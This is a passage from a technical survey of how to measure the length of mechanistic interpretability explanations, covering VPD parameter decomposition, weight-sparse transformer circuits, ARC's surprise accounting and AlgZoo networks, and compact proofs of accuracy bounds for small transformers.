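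A decomposition can meet the stated conditions and still be a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a made-up component for each input, which produces the right output by itself, and a leftover component that makes the total equal the original weights. Only one component is active on each input, and none of them has anything to do with how the network works. To rule this out, both papers require that the unused components can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. The made-up components would fail this test because leaving a few unused ones switched on would change the output.

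*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and trains a second network to predict how important each is on a given input. It tests random combinations of removals because no one can check them all. Bushnaq and colleagues found that random checks miss the worst cases, so their method, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals. Its training objective has five terms. Two penalise errors under random and adversarial removals, one penalises the number of important subcomponents, one penalises subcomponents that are important too often, and one keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

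They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. The subcomponents also split much less than the features of transcoders, which replace part of a layer with a sparse substitute. When they made the transcoder dictionary eight times larger, 57.0% of the entries in the small dictionary had more than one close match in the large one. The figure for VPD subcomponents was 2.7%.

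The 9,972 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, and the matrices they come from contain 28 million. The dictionary is therefore about as long as the weights. The decomposition does reduce what a reader has to inspect for one position, to between 1% and 3% of those weights. Naming the 205 subcomponents takes about 2,700 bits per position, far more than the 15.6 bits of an entry in the lookup table. The network that predicts which subcomponents matter could replace the list of names, but its stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study.

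Accuracy is also limited. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary can make the output worse still, raising the KL divergence from the original model's output to 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up many tiny irrelevant effects, but they expect much more robustness to be achievable.

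They also point out that a short description of the weights used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. Two simple subcomponents can interact in a complicated way when their signals combine inside a neuron, and the objective counts the description length of the subcomponents but not of their interaction.

### Circuit size in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured connections directly. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They wanted to make the network itself easier to describe, instead of searching for a short description of an ordinary one.

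One study used 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the study removed as many nodes (single neurons or channels) as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. It measured circuit size as the average number of edges left, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

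The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. If the model has a million nodes, naming 12 of them takes 240 bits. The edges take another 137 bits at 8 bits per weight. Gao and colleagues freeze removed nodes at their average values instead of setting them to zero, which could add a constant for each remaining node, for another 96 bits. The total is about 470 bits, plus the bits needed to define attention and the other standard operations in the reference language. A lookup table for a choice between two answers takes one bit per prompt, so the circuit is shorter once the range includes more than about 470 prompts.

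A smaller circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the signal would weaken as lists grew longer, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This very short explanation describes a method that works only within a limited range.

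Edge counts are closer to bit counts than component counts are, because each edge contains only one number. They still omit the bits needed to identify each edge, which increase with the size of the model. An edge takes about 35 bits in a model with 10,000 nodes and 48 bits in one with a million, so if the smaller model's circuit had 16 times as many edges, it would take only about 12 times as many bits. The circuits also only have to do the task well, not reproduce the model's mistakes.

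To use this method, Gao and colleagues had to train new models, which are very inefficient to run. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Experiments that link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one are promising but preliminary.

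*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Such explanations help people understand the network, but they don't necessarily shorten its description. A 60-character sentence takes 480 bits at 8 bits per character, while the weight it explains takes at most 16. The sentence saves bits only if it lets a reader work out many weights at once or omit them from the description.

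## Charging the explanation for what it fails to predict

Leaving things out makes an explanation shorter, so the bit count has to include the residual, the part of the network's behaviour that the explanation fails to predict.

Suppose one explanation of a network that adds modulo 113 takes 500 bits and predicts 99% of the network's answers, while another takes 2,000 bits and predicts them all. To recover every answer from the first explanation, a reader also needs corrections for the inputs it gets wrong. Identifying which 1% of the 12,769 inputs these are takes about 1,030 bits, and giving the network's answers there takes about another 870. That brings the first explanation to about 2,400 bits, which is longer than the second.

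Unless the mistakes follow a pattern, the residual grows in proportion to the number of inputs, as the lookup table does. At a 1% error rate, the residual takes 0.15 bits per input and the table takes 6.82, so an explanation can be at most about 46 times shorter than the table, however short its rule. At a 10% error rate, which Huang, Bakalova and colleagues allowed for their D-RASP programs, the limit is about 5.5 times for a task with 50 equally common answers.

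If an explanation assigns probability 1 to a wrong answer even once, encoding the correct answer takes infinitely many bits, so the explanation has to include an estimate of how often it will be wrong.

### Surprise accounting

ARC's scoring method adds the two parts together. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

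The second term, the residual, measures how improbable the behaviour remains given the explanation. The first term counts the explanation's free parameters, meaning the number of times something happened to work out for no apparent reason. If an explanation relies on a weight being positive when it could just as easily have been negative, that adds one bit. A deduction that would hold for any weights adds nothing, even if it fills several pages, so this term can be much smaller than the number of bits in the written explanation. ARC compares the total to the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that adds a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of the model's misfit.

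ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight inputs all go into both a top half and a bottom half, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The task is to explain why the circuit always outputs TRUE even though its gates look randomly chosen.

Eight inputs have 2⁸, or 256, possible settings. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each setting, so the outputs take 256 bits.

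The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so specifying which takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces the description of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. All 256 outputs take 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each half has 14 gate inputs that may have a NOT, and the final gate has one input from each half, which makes 15 pairs of corresponding inputs. In each of the eight first-layer pairs, exactly one input has a NOT. In each of the other seven, either both inputs have one or neither does. Each pair could have followed the opposite rule, so the pattern adds 15 bits.

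Matching gates in the first layer therefore receive opposite signals, with a correlation of −1. If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are also opposite. If both are the same kind, the correlation disappears when averaged over the two possibilities, two ANDs or two ORs. The explanation does not yet include any pattern in the ANDs and ORs, so it assigns all combinations equal probability, and the correlation halves at each layer, to −0.5, then −0.25, then −0.125 at the final gate. This lowers the chance that both inputs to the OR are FALSE from 25% to 21.875%, so the probability of TRUE is now 78.125%. The 256 outputs then take 91.17 bits, and adding 16 bits for the explanation gives a total of 107.17.

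The last observation is that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this adds 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, which say for example that NOT (A AND B) equals (NOT A) OR (NOT B), the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One half must therefore be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and the residual is zero.

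| Observations included | Explanation (bits) | Probability of TRUE | Outputs (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOTs saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself, but the final explanation depends on it. An investigator who tested observations one at a time and kept only those with a clear benefit might have discarded it.

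### The difference from choosing a model by MDL

This closely resembles a two-part code, and a reader asked ARC how surprise accounting differs from MDL. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that the two have the same basic motivation but apply to different problems. MDL selects a model for a dataset. If the dataset is the 256 inputs with their outputs, MDL would select a much simpler circuit that always outputs TRUE, whatever its inputs, or "x₁ OR NOT x₁" if it has to use gates. Surprise accounting keeps the original circuit and scores explanations of why that circuit behaves as it does.

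The same difference changes the baseline. An entropy-coded lookup table for 256 identical answers takes almost no bits, because its code is based on the outputs. In surprise accounting, an explanation can make TRUE more probable only by referring to something in the circuit, so the baseline is 256 bits. The scores still depend on ARC's choice of reference class.

### When to stop looking for a better explanation

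ARC's standard for full understanding compares the total surprise with the bits of optimization that produced the behaviour. Selecting one of 2ᵏ equally likely possibilities takes k bits. If the two numbers match, ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation, so the search can stop.

The amount of optimization in the circuit follows from how ARC built it. ARC chose the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half and joined the two with an OR. The random choices in the top half did nothing to make the output TRUE, so they don't count. Matching the bottom half to the top fixed 7 gates and 14 possible NOTs, which is 21 bits. Treating the final gate's two inputs alike fixed one more bit, and making that gate an OR fixed another. The total is 23 bits, the same as the total surprise.

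The AlgZoo networks are a harder test because training produced them. The simplest one that ARC analyses in detail is a recurrent network with 10 parameters that finds the position of the smaller of two numbers. It reads the numbers one at a time, updates two hidden neurons after each, and gets about one input in 13,000 wrong.

The network gives each position a score and picks the position with the higher score. Its neurons only multiply, add, and replace negative values with zero. The network divides the plane of possible number pairs (x₀, x₁) into six wedge-shaped regions. Within each region, the difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. In four of the regions, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer switches, so their coefficients have to be almost equal.

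ARC counts the surprise in this explanation as follows:

- Rescaling the neurons to simplify the weights adds nothing, because it gives an equivalent network whatever the weights are.
- Checking the signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is above or below 1 in size, adds 14 bits.
- Checking which coefficient is larger in each of four regions adds 4 bits.
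- Checking that the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two regions adds 11 bits per region, or 22 in all.

The explanation therefore takes about 40 bits. Almost nothing remains to be explained, because the calculation predicts an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 12,900, close to the measured rate. It also shows that the network can be improved so that it is always correct, by setting each of the 10 parameters to 1 or −1 in the right pattern.

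ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimization in training, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. It therefore regards the network as fully understood, but it did not measure the optimization independently.

### Estimating the bits of optimization

The weights usually provide a loose upper bound. At 32 bits per parameter, the small network's weights take 320 bits, eight times as many as ARC's explanation.

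We could get a tighter estimate by drawing weights at random and counting how often the resulting network does as well as the trained one. If one draw in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, did as well, selecting such a network would take 40 bits. The true figure is probably a little lower. Swapping the two hidden neurons gives an equally accurate network with a different pattern of signs, so there are at least two ways to satisfy ARC's conditions, which saves one bit. Quite different networks may also do as well. If random draws succeeded once in 2³⁰ attempts, about 10 bits of the surprise in ARC's explanation would be unnecessary, and a better explanation might exist. This test might be feasible for a network with 10 parameters, but random draws would almost never find a good large network.

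The training process can add bits that don't show up as structure in the weights. Someone who trains 1,000 networks and keeps the best one adds at most 10 bits of selection. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers an extreme case, in which the training algorithm tries random weights until it finds a network whose average output is unusual purely by luck. An explanation can include the fact that this search took place, but it can't give a short structural reason for the result. ARC therefore wants to build explanations alongside training, so that they can reflect how the network was selected.

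The number of bits in a trained network's weights can also be a very poor estimate of its description length. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without human examples, so in principle a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce all the weights of a very large network. But that program takes an enormous amount of computation to run and does not describe how the finished network chooses a move. An ARC researcher suggested in 2026 that an explanation might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run, but acknowledged that this part of the agenda was still half-baked.

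### The larger AlgZoo networks

ARC's next network has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than for the smaller one. The analysis led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

Checking one region at a time becomes infeasible as networks get deeper, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. A recurrent network gets deeper with each input it processes. ARC's 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons and takes 10 numbers as input, so there are 160 points at which a neuron can be active or inactive. This gives 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations, though not all of them occur. The weights take only 13,824 bits at 32 bits each. At one bit per region, an explanation that checked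 more than 13,824 regions would be longer than the weights and fail the stopping rule.

ARC instead looked for meaningful signals in the 432-parameter network and found them in five neurons. One approximately tracks the largest number before the latest one, or zero if the earlier numbers are all negative. Another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, which in two of them leaves out one particular earlier number. Leaving out a number is useful because it lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is 99% accurate but needs 22 hidden neurons.

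The trained network has only 16 neurons, and most of the 11 that ARC did not explain are densely connected to the others. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built network. It also had no good way to handle the errors in its approximations, so it could not use its findings to estimate the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

Readers have made some progress since. One found that the signals going into four of the neurons closely follow a combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, in proportions that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in those signals, but the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce it.

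Martin Keane found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, which makes it unlikely that a small circuit accounts for most of the network's performance. He also found that the network is always right when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. For these inputs, he worked out which neurons are active at each step. With these known, every step is linear, so the steps combine into a single matrix for each pair of positions the two numbers can occupy. But if the network makes no mistakes on these inputs, its 4.7% error rate must come from the other eight numbers, which the calculation leaves out. ARC asked for an estimate of accuracy that derives the relevant correlations from the weights, and none of these analyses provides one.

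### Estimating accuracy without sampling

Running the network on 10,000 random inputs gives an estimate of its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, and takes some 29 million multiplications. ARC's second test of an explanation is whether an estimate based on it can be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. For the 10-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of samples to match. For the 432-parameter network, ARC would consider matching sampling a major breakthrough, and it considers full understanding, as measured by surprise accounting, even harder.

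ARC requires the estimate to be mechanistic, meaning that it follows from the network's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of the term but gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate is only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 inputs to the rest. Raising the mechanistic estimate to 1 requires an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

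This strictness matters most for rare failures. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with about 3 million samples in all. The smaller sample is enough only if the conditions are independent, which is a claim about the network's structure.

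ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can match sampling for any network, given an explanation whose length is at most proportional to that of the weights. In the first version of this conjecture, the explanation could contain the answer itself, much as the symbol T could stand for a whole lookup table. ARC closed this loophole by requiring one explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

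So far the main successes are with networks that have random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average outputs of simple layered networks without running them. It approximates the distribution of signals in each layer, starting from bell curves and correcting for the most important deviations. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But training can make more complicated deviations important, and the method doesn't track those.

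ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, launched a competition in 2026 to improve on these estimates. The competition covers only networks with random weights, but the 432-parameter network is trained and also recurrent. AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as "remarkably hard". ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder than ordinary layered ones, even with random weights, because they use the same weights at every step.

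### When a lookup table is good enough

Under surprise accounting, ARC accepts a lookup table as the explanation of a network that has memorized facts, unless another explanation has a lower total surprise. An explanation that used some pattern in how the network generalizes might achieve this. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, ARC doesn't expect any explanation to do better than treating the outputs as random.

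A table can also be the last part of an otherwise structural explanation. ARC describes a circuit with 100 input bits, only 10 of which affect the output. The circuit outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 settings of those 10 bits, and the difference from 50% is pure chance. The explanation should identify the 10 relevant inputs, which takes about 44 bits, but there is no reason for the 49%, and the only way to find it is to check all 1,024 cases. A table of their outputs takes 1,024 bits, so the complete description takes about 1,070 bits, while a table for all 100 inputs would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

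It is hard to know when to stop looking for structure. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which a former ARC researcher wrote in 2025, argues that once some of a network's behaviour counts as unexplainable, it's unclear where to draw the line. ARC was then considering treating facts such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" as brute regularities in a chess-playing network. A researcher who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that this had been worrying, because "the model tells the truth" might then count as a brute fact too. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from the computation itself, and accepts unexplained regularities only in the data, such as "Obama" often following "Barack".

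The stopping rule can give a positive reason to accept a table. If a network has learned 1,000 yes-or-no labels that someone chose by tossing a coin, selecting a network that gets them all right takes about 1,000 bits of optimization, which is also about the length of a table of the labels. But if a network gives the right sums for 501,501 pairs of numbers, failing to find a shorter explanation is not enough reason to accept a 5-million-bit table of its answers. The investigator would also need evidence that training had to select those answers one by one.

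## Using proof length in place of description length

An investigator can also use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and then measure the length of the proof instead of the explanation. Gross and colleagues developed this method, called compact proofs, on their 151 transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. When a gap in the explanation leaves the investigator unable to show something about the network, the proof guarantees a lower accuracy.

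Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that computes a number from the network's weights. The second is an argument, written once by hand, that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short compared with the weights, so Gross and colleagues approximate the length of the whole proof by the length of a step-by-step record of the program's run, measured in arithmetic operations.

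The simplest program runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, and its record is the lookup table with the working added for every entry. At the other extreme, an almost empty proof shows that the accuracy is at least 0%. In an interview by Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross described the baseline between these extremes. Running the network on half of the inputs can guarantee an accuracy of up to 50%, with half the work and no understanding of the network. An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof that improves on this baseline.

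### How understanding removes cases

The network has a single attention layer and gives its answer at the last position in the sequence. Gross and colleagues found that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 31, 50, 47, the 50 receives about 41 times as much attention as the 47. The network then copies what it attends to by raising that number's output score more than any other's. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

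The first shortcut needs only a little of this. The attention layer's output is a weighted average of contributions from the four positions, so the network must be right on a mixed sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain only the maximum, the last number and copies of one other number. Instead of 12, 31, 50, 47, the program can check sequences such as 12, 12, 50, 47 and 31, 31, 50, 47. The order of the numbers also hardly affects the network's output, so the program assumes the worst order instead of trying them all. Together, these two reductions leave about 180,000 cases to check.

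Each case also takes little computation to check, because the program computes the effects of single numbers and pairs once and then reuses them. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, the number of different numbers that can appear. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average, while they estimate 2⁴⁷ operations for brute force. Counting directly, at about 2¹⁶ operations per input, would put the brute-force total nearer 2⁴⁰, but the cubic proof would still need about 30,000 times fewer operations.

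Shorter proofs use the fact that attention rises steeply with size. If the maximum is far enough above a smaller number, the smaller number's exact value makes little difference. The program can therefore cover all sufficiently small numbers with one check, using the worst contribution any of them could make. This leaves 2,080 pairs of a maximum and a last number, each with a few possible numbers of copies. When the second-largest number is too close to the maximum, the program counts the input as wrong. These sub-cubic proofs take about 2²¹ operations, and the best of them guarantees 70.2% accuracy on average.

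The guarantee also depends on how carefully the investigator handles the worst cases. Suppose one part of the network adds 10y to a score and another subtracts 10y, where y is 0 or 1. The total is always 0, but a program that finds each part's worst case separately gets 0 − 10 = −10, because it lets y be 0 in one part and 1 in the other. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee falls to 34.9%.

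In the table below, v is the vocabulary size (64 here), k is the number of inputs in a sequence (4) and d is the width of the network's internal signals (32).

| Proof | Growth in length | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
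| Sub-cubic, attention reduced to its main directions | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, attention matrices never multiplied out | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

### Proof length as the range widens

Doubling the vocabulary makes the brute-force proof for four numbers 32 times as long, the cubic proof 8 times and the sub-cubic proof 4 times. Longer sequences make the brute-force proof much longer relative to the other two, because the sequence length k is an exponent only in the brute-force formula. Gross and colleagues trained new sets of networks on wider ranges and reused the same proof strategies.

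| Task | Brute force | Cubic proof | Sub-cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers below 64 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵, guarantees 95.3% | 2²¹, guarantees 70.2% |
| 5 numbers below 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶, guarantees 94.1% | 2²², guarantees 70.5% |
| 10 numbers below 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸, guarantees 91.4% | 2²³, guarantees 67.4% |
| 20 numbers below 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹, guarantees 88.4% | 2²⁴, guarantees 56.1% |
| 10 numbers below 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹, guarantees 88.2% | 2²⁴, guarantees 62.2% |

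From the first row to the fourth, the number of possible inputs rises from 2²⁴ to 2¹²⁰, while the cubic proof becomes only 16 times as long. Nobody could check 2¹²⁰ unrelated answers with a proof that short, so these networks must treat most of their inputs alike. But each row describes separately trained networks, so the table doesn't show what happens when one network receives inputs outside its training range.

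Proof length that grows with v² or v³ also isn't a sign of many narrow rules. The network receives each number as a separate symbol with its own weights, and nothing in the input marks 50 and 51 as neighbours. Gross told Filan that the proofs therefore always treat different maxima as different cases. Even a perfect explanation needs a program that reads every weight, so a proof whose length is proportional to the number of weights is about the shortest we can hope for.

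### Unexplained dimensionality

A programmer might shorten a computation without learning anything about the network. Gross and colleagues therefore also count a proof's unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. They separate steps whose form the explanation accounts for from black boxes, whose outputs the program can only tabulate. A black box that gives two numbers for each of 64 inputs counts as 128 dimensions.

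The brute-force proof treats the whole network as one black box with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ dimensions. The cubic proof needs three 64 × 64 tables, which show how much attention each number receives for each last number, how copying each number affects each output score, and how the last number directly affects each score. Two small tables for position bring the total to 12,800, or about 2¹⁴.

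Across the proof strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues consider this suggestive evidence that shortening a proof requires understanding. This trend doesn't mean that the proofs compress the network itself. The cubic proof leaves more numbers unexplained than the network's 8,320 weights because it multiplies narrow matrices out into full tables. The proofs with about 2¹² unexplained dimensions leave roughly half as many numbers unexplained as there are weights.

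### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

A guarantee of 70% accuracy is weak for networks that are right 99.92% of the time. The gap comes mainly from small parts of the network that the explanation ignores. For example, zeroing the part of the attention that depends on position changes the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so that part seems to do nothing useful. But it isn't exactly zero, and a proof has to allow for the most harm it could do.

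These allowances grow quickly when they combine. If 1,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3, but in the worst case it is 10. A similar problem arises with the attention table, which is a product of four matrices. One direction in the table, which corresponds to the number's size, is about 620 times as strong as the next. A program can save work by taking the main direction out of each matrix instead of multiplying the matrices together. The four small remainders look like noise and stay small in the real product, but proving that they stay small this way requires the multiplication the program was meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues assumed the worst combination, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. A better way of bounding the remainders brought the guarantee back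 to 31.6%.

A more faithful explanation improves the guarantee when the type of proof stays the same. Among proofs that approximate the attention table by its main direction, the guarantee was higher for networks in which that direction was more dominant. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the direction's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. The trend reverses across different types of proof, because the shortest proofs rely on more of the explanation and therefore leave out more of the network.

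ARC, which funded the work, thinks compounding errors make provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. A proof has to cover every way parts of the network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. ARC adds that proving something lacks structure is generally hard. The digits of π look random, for instance, but nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often. ARC's estimate for the max-of-four network, which assumes that the unexplained parts have no structure, came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

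Gross told Filan that he had not yet found a "fundamental total obstacle" to scaling proofs, and suggested three approaches. Researchers could fine-tune a network to suppress noise that serves no purpose. If the noise comes from parts that are useful elsewhere, they could rearrange the network so that interference stays small by design instead of by luck. They could also check a random sample of the possible interactions and accept a guarantee that holds only with high probability. The first two would produce a proof about an altered network, and the third gives up certainty, which is the main reason for wanting a proof.

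Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether proofs can work for larger networks. Their more modest claim, that proofs can test understanding, doesn't depend on scaling. On this view, a weak guarantee shows where the explanation has gaps. ARC's objection weakens this use too, since an investigator might fully understand the important parts and still be unable to prove that the noise is harmless.

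### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The max-of-four networks have no MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that follow attention in an ordinary transformer. MLP layers are harder to compress because each neuron replaces negative values with zero, so its effects on different inputs can't simply be added together. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies such a layer in a transformer that adds modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the layer's 512 neurons, but not how the neurons compute those outputs.

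The network represents numbers by sines and cosines at a few frequencies. At one frequency k, each neuron has its own phase φ, and its contribution to the score for a possible answer c is like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. With enough neurons, the sum of the rectangles approaches an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π,

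where ReLU means replacing negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, which is the correct answer. One formula thus replaces a separate account of each neuron.

The proof then has to bound the difference between the rectangles and the curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude, which limits the area between the curve and a rectangle of a given width. The program adds up these limits in one pass through the neurons, without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs, and the result holds for every a, b and c.

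Yip and colleagues obtained error bounds between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral for the four frequencies in their main network. A bound below 100% carries some information, but the actual errors were only 3% to 5%. The rectangles are too dense in some places and too sparse in others, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues could not find a way to account for the cancellation without much computation, so they ran into the same difficulty as Gross and colleagues.

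They also trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires. These networks had 358 frequencies in total, and the integral was a good approximation for 295. The median error bound for those was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. These bounds apply to the error in one layer and do not guarantee the whole network's accuracy.

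### Proofs that separate rival explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare explanations. Their main task uses the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as carrying out both. Other researchers had proposed two algorithms for such networks.

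In one of these explanations, each neuron responds the same way to all rearrangements in the same block, called a coset. Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed one, in which the network learns a small set of vectors, and every rearrangement maps each vector to one in the same set. Each neuron handles a pair of these vectors. The contributions of all the pairs add up to a score for each possible answer, which depends only on how that answer differs from the right one.

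Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. It then calculates the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the others in the idealised network, and a bound on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than the bound for a pair of inputs, the real network must be right on that pair. With the new explanation, symmetry makes the margin the same for all 14,400 pairs, so one run of the idealised network is enough to find it.

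The program receives the explanation as text, but its guarantee must hold even if the text is false. This closes a loophole in description length, where an explanation could count as short by using a single symbol for the whole lookup table. An explanation could still list all the answers, but the program would have to check them against the network, which would take as long as brute force.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The new explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of them and close to 0% for about half, with an average of 50.4%. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Its running time grows with the square of the number of rearrangements instead of the cube. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

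Many of the failures were informative. Inspection showed that the weights of 45 networks departed from the new explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors were missing. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. An experiment that altered the networks' internal signals had been less able to tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one. When Wu and colleagues repeated it on a network that could not be using the coset explanation, the results still supported that explanation.

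However, a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the guarantee also depends on how someone turns the explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions for the coset version. The coset explanation is right that the neurons treat cosets alike, but it omits how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

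### Towards larger models

All these proofs required people to study one kind of network and write an argument for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on many layers at once. The proof uses the crosscoder's features as a description of the network and bounds the error layer by layer. Each layer can enlarge the error it receives by some maximum factor, and adds its own. If that factor were 2, ten layers could multiply the first error by 1,024.

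The researchers applied this to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained a meaningful bound for single MLP layers, but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. When they trained the crosscoder to reduce this part, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance of the full set of features in one layer, compared with 10% without that training.

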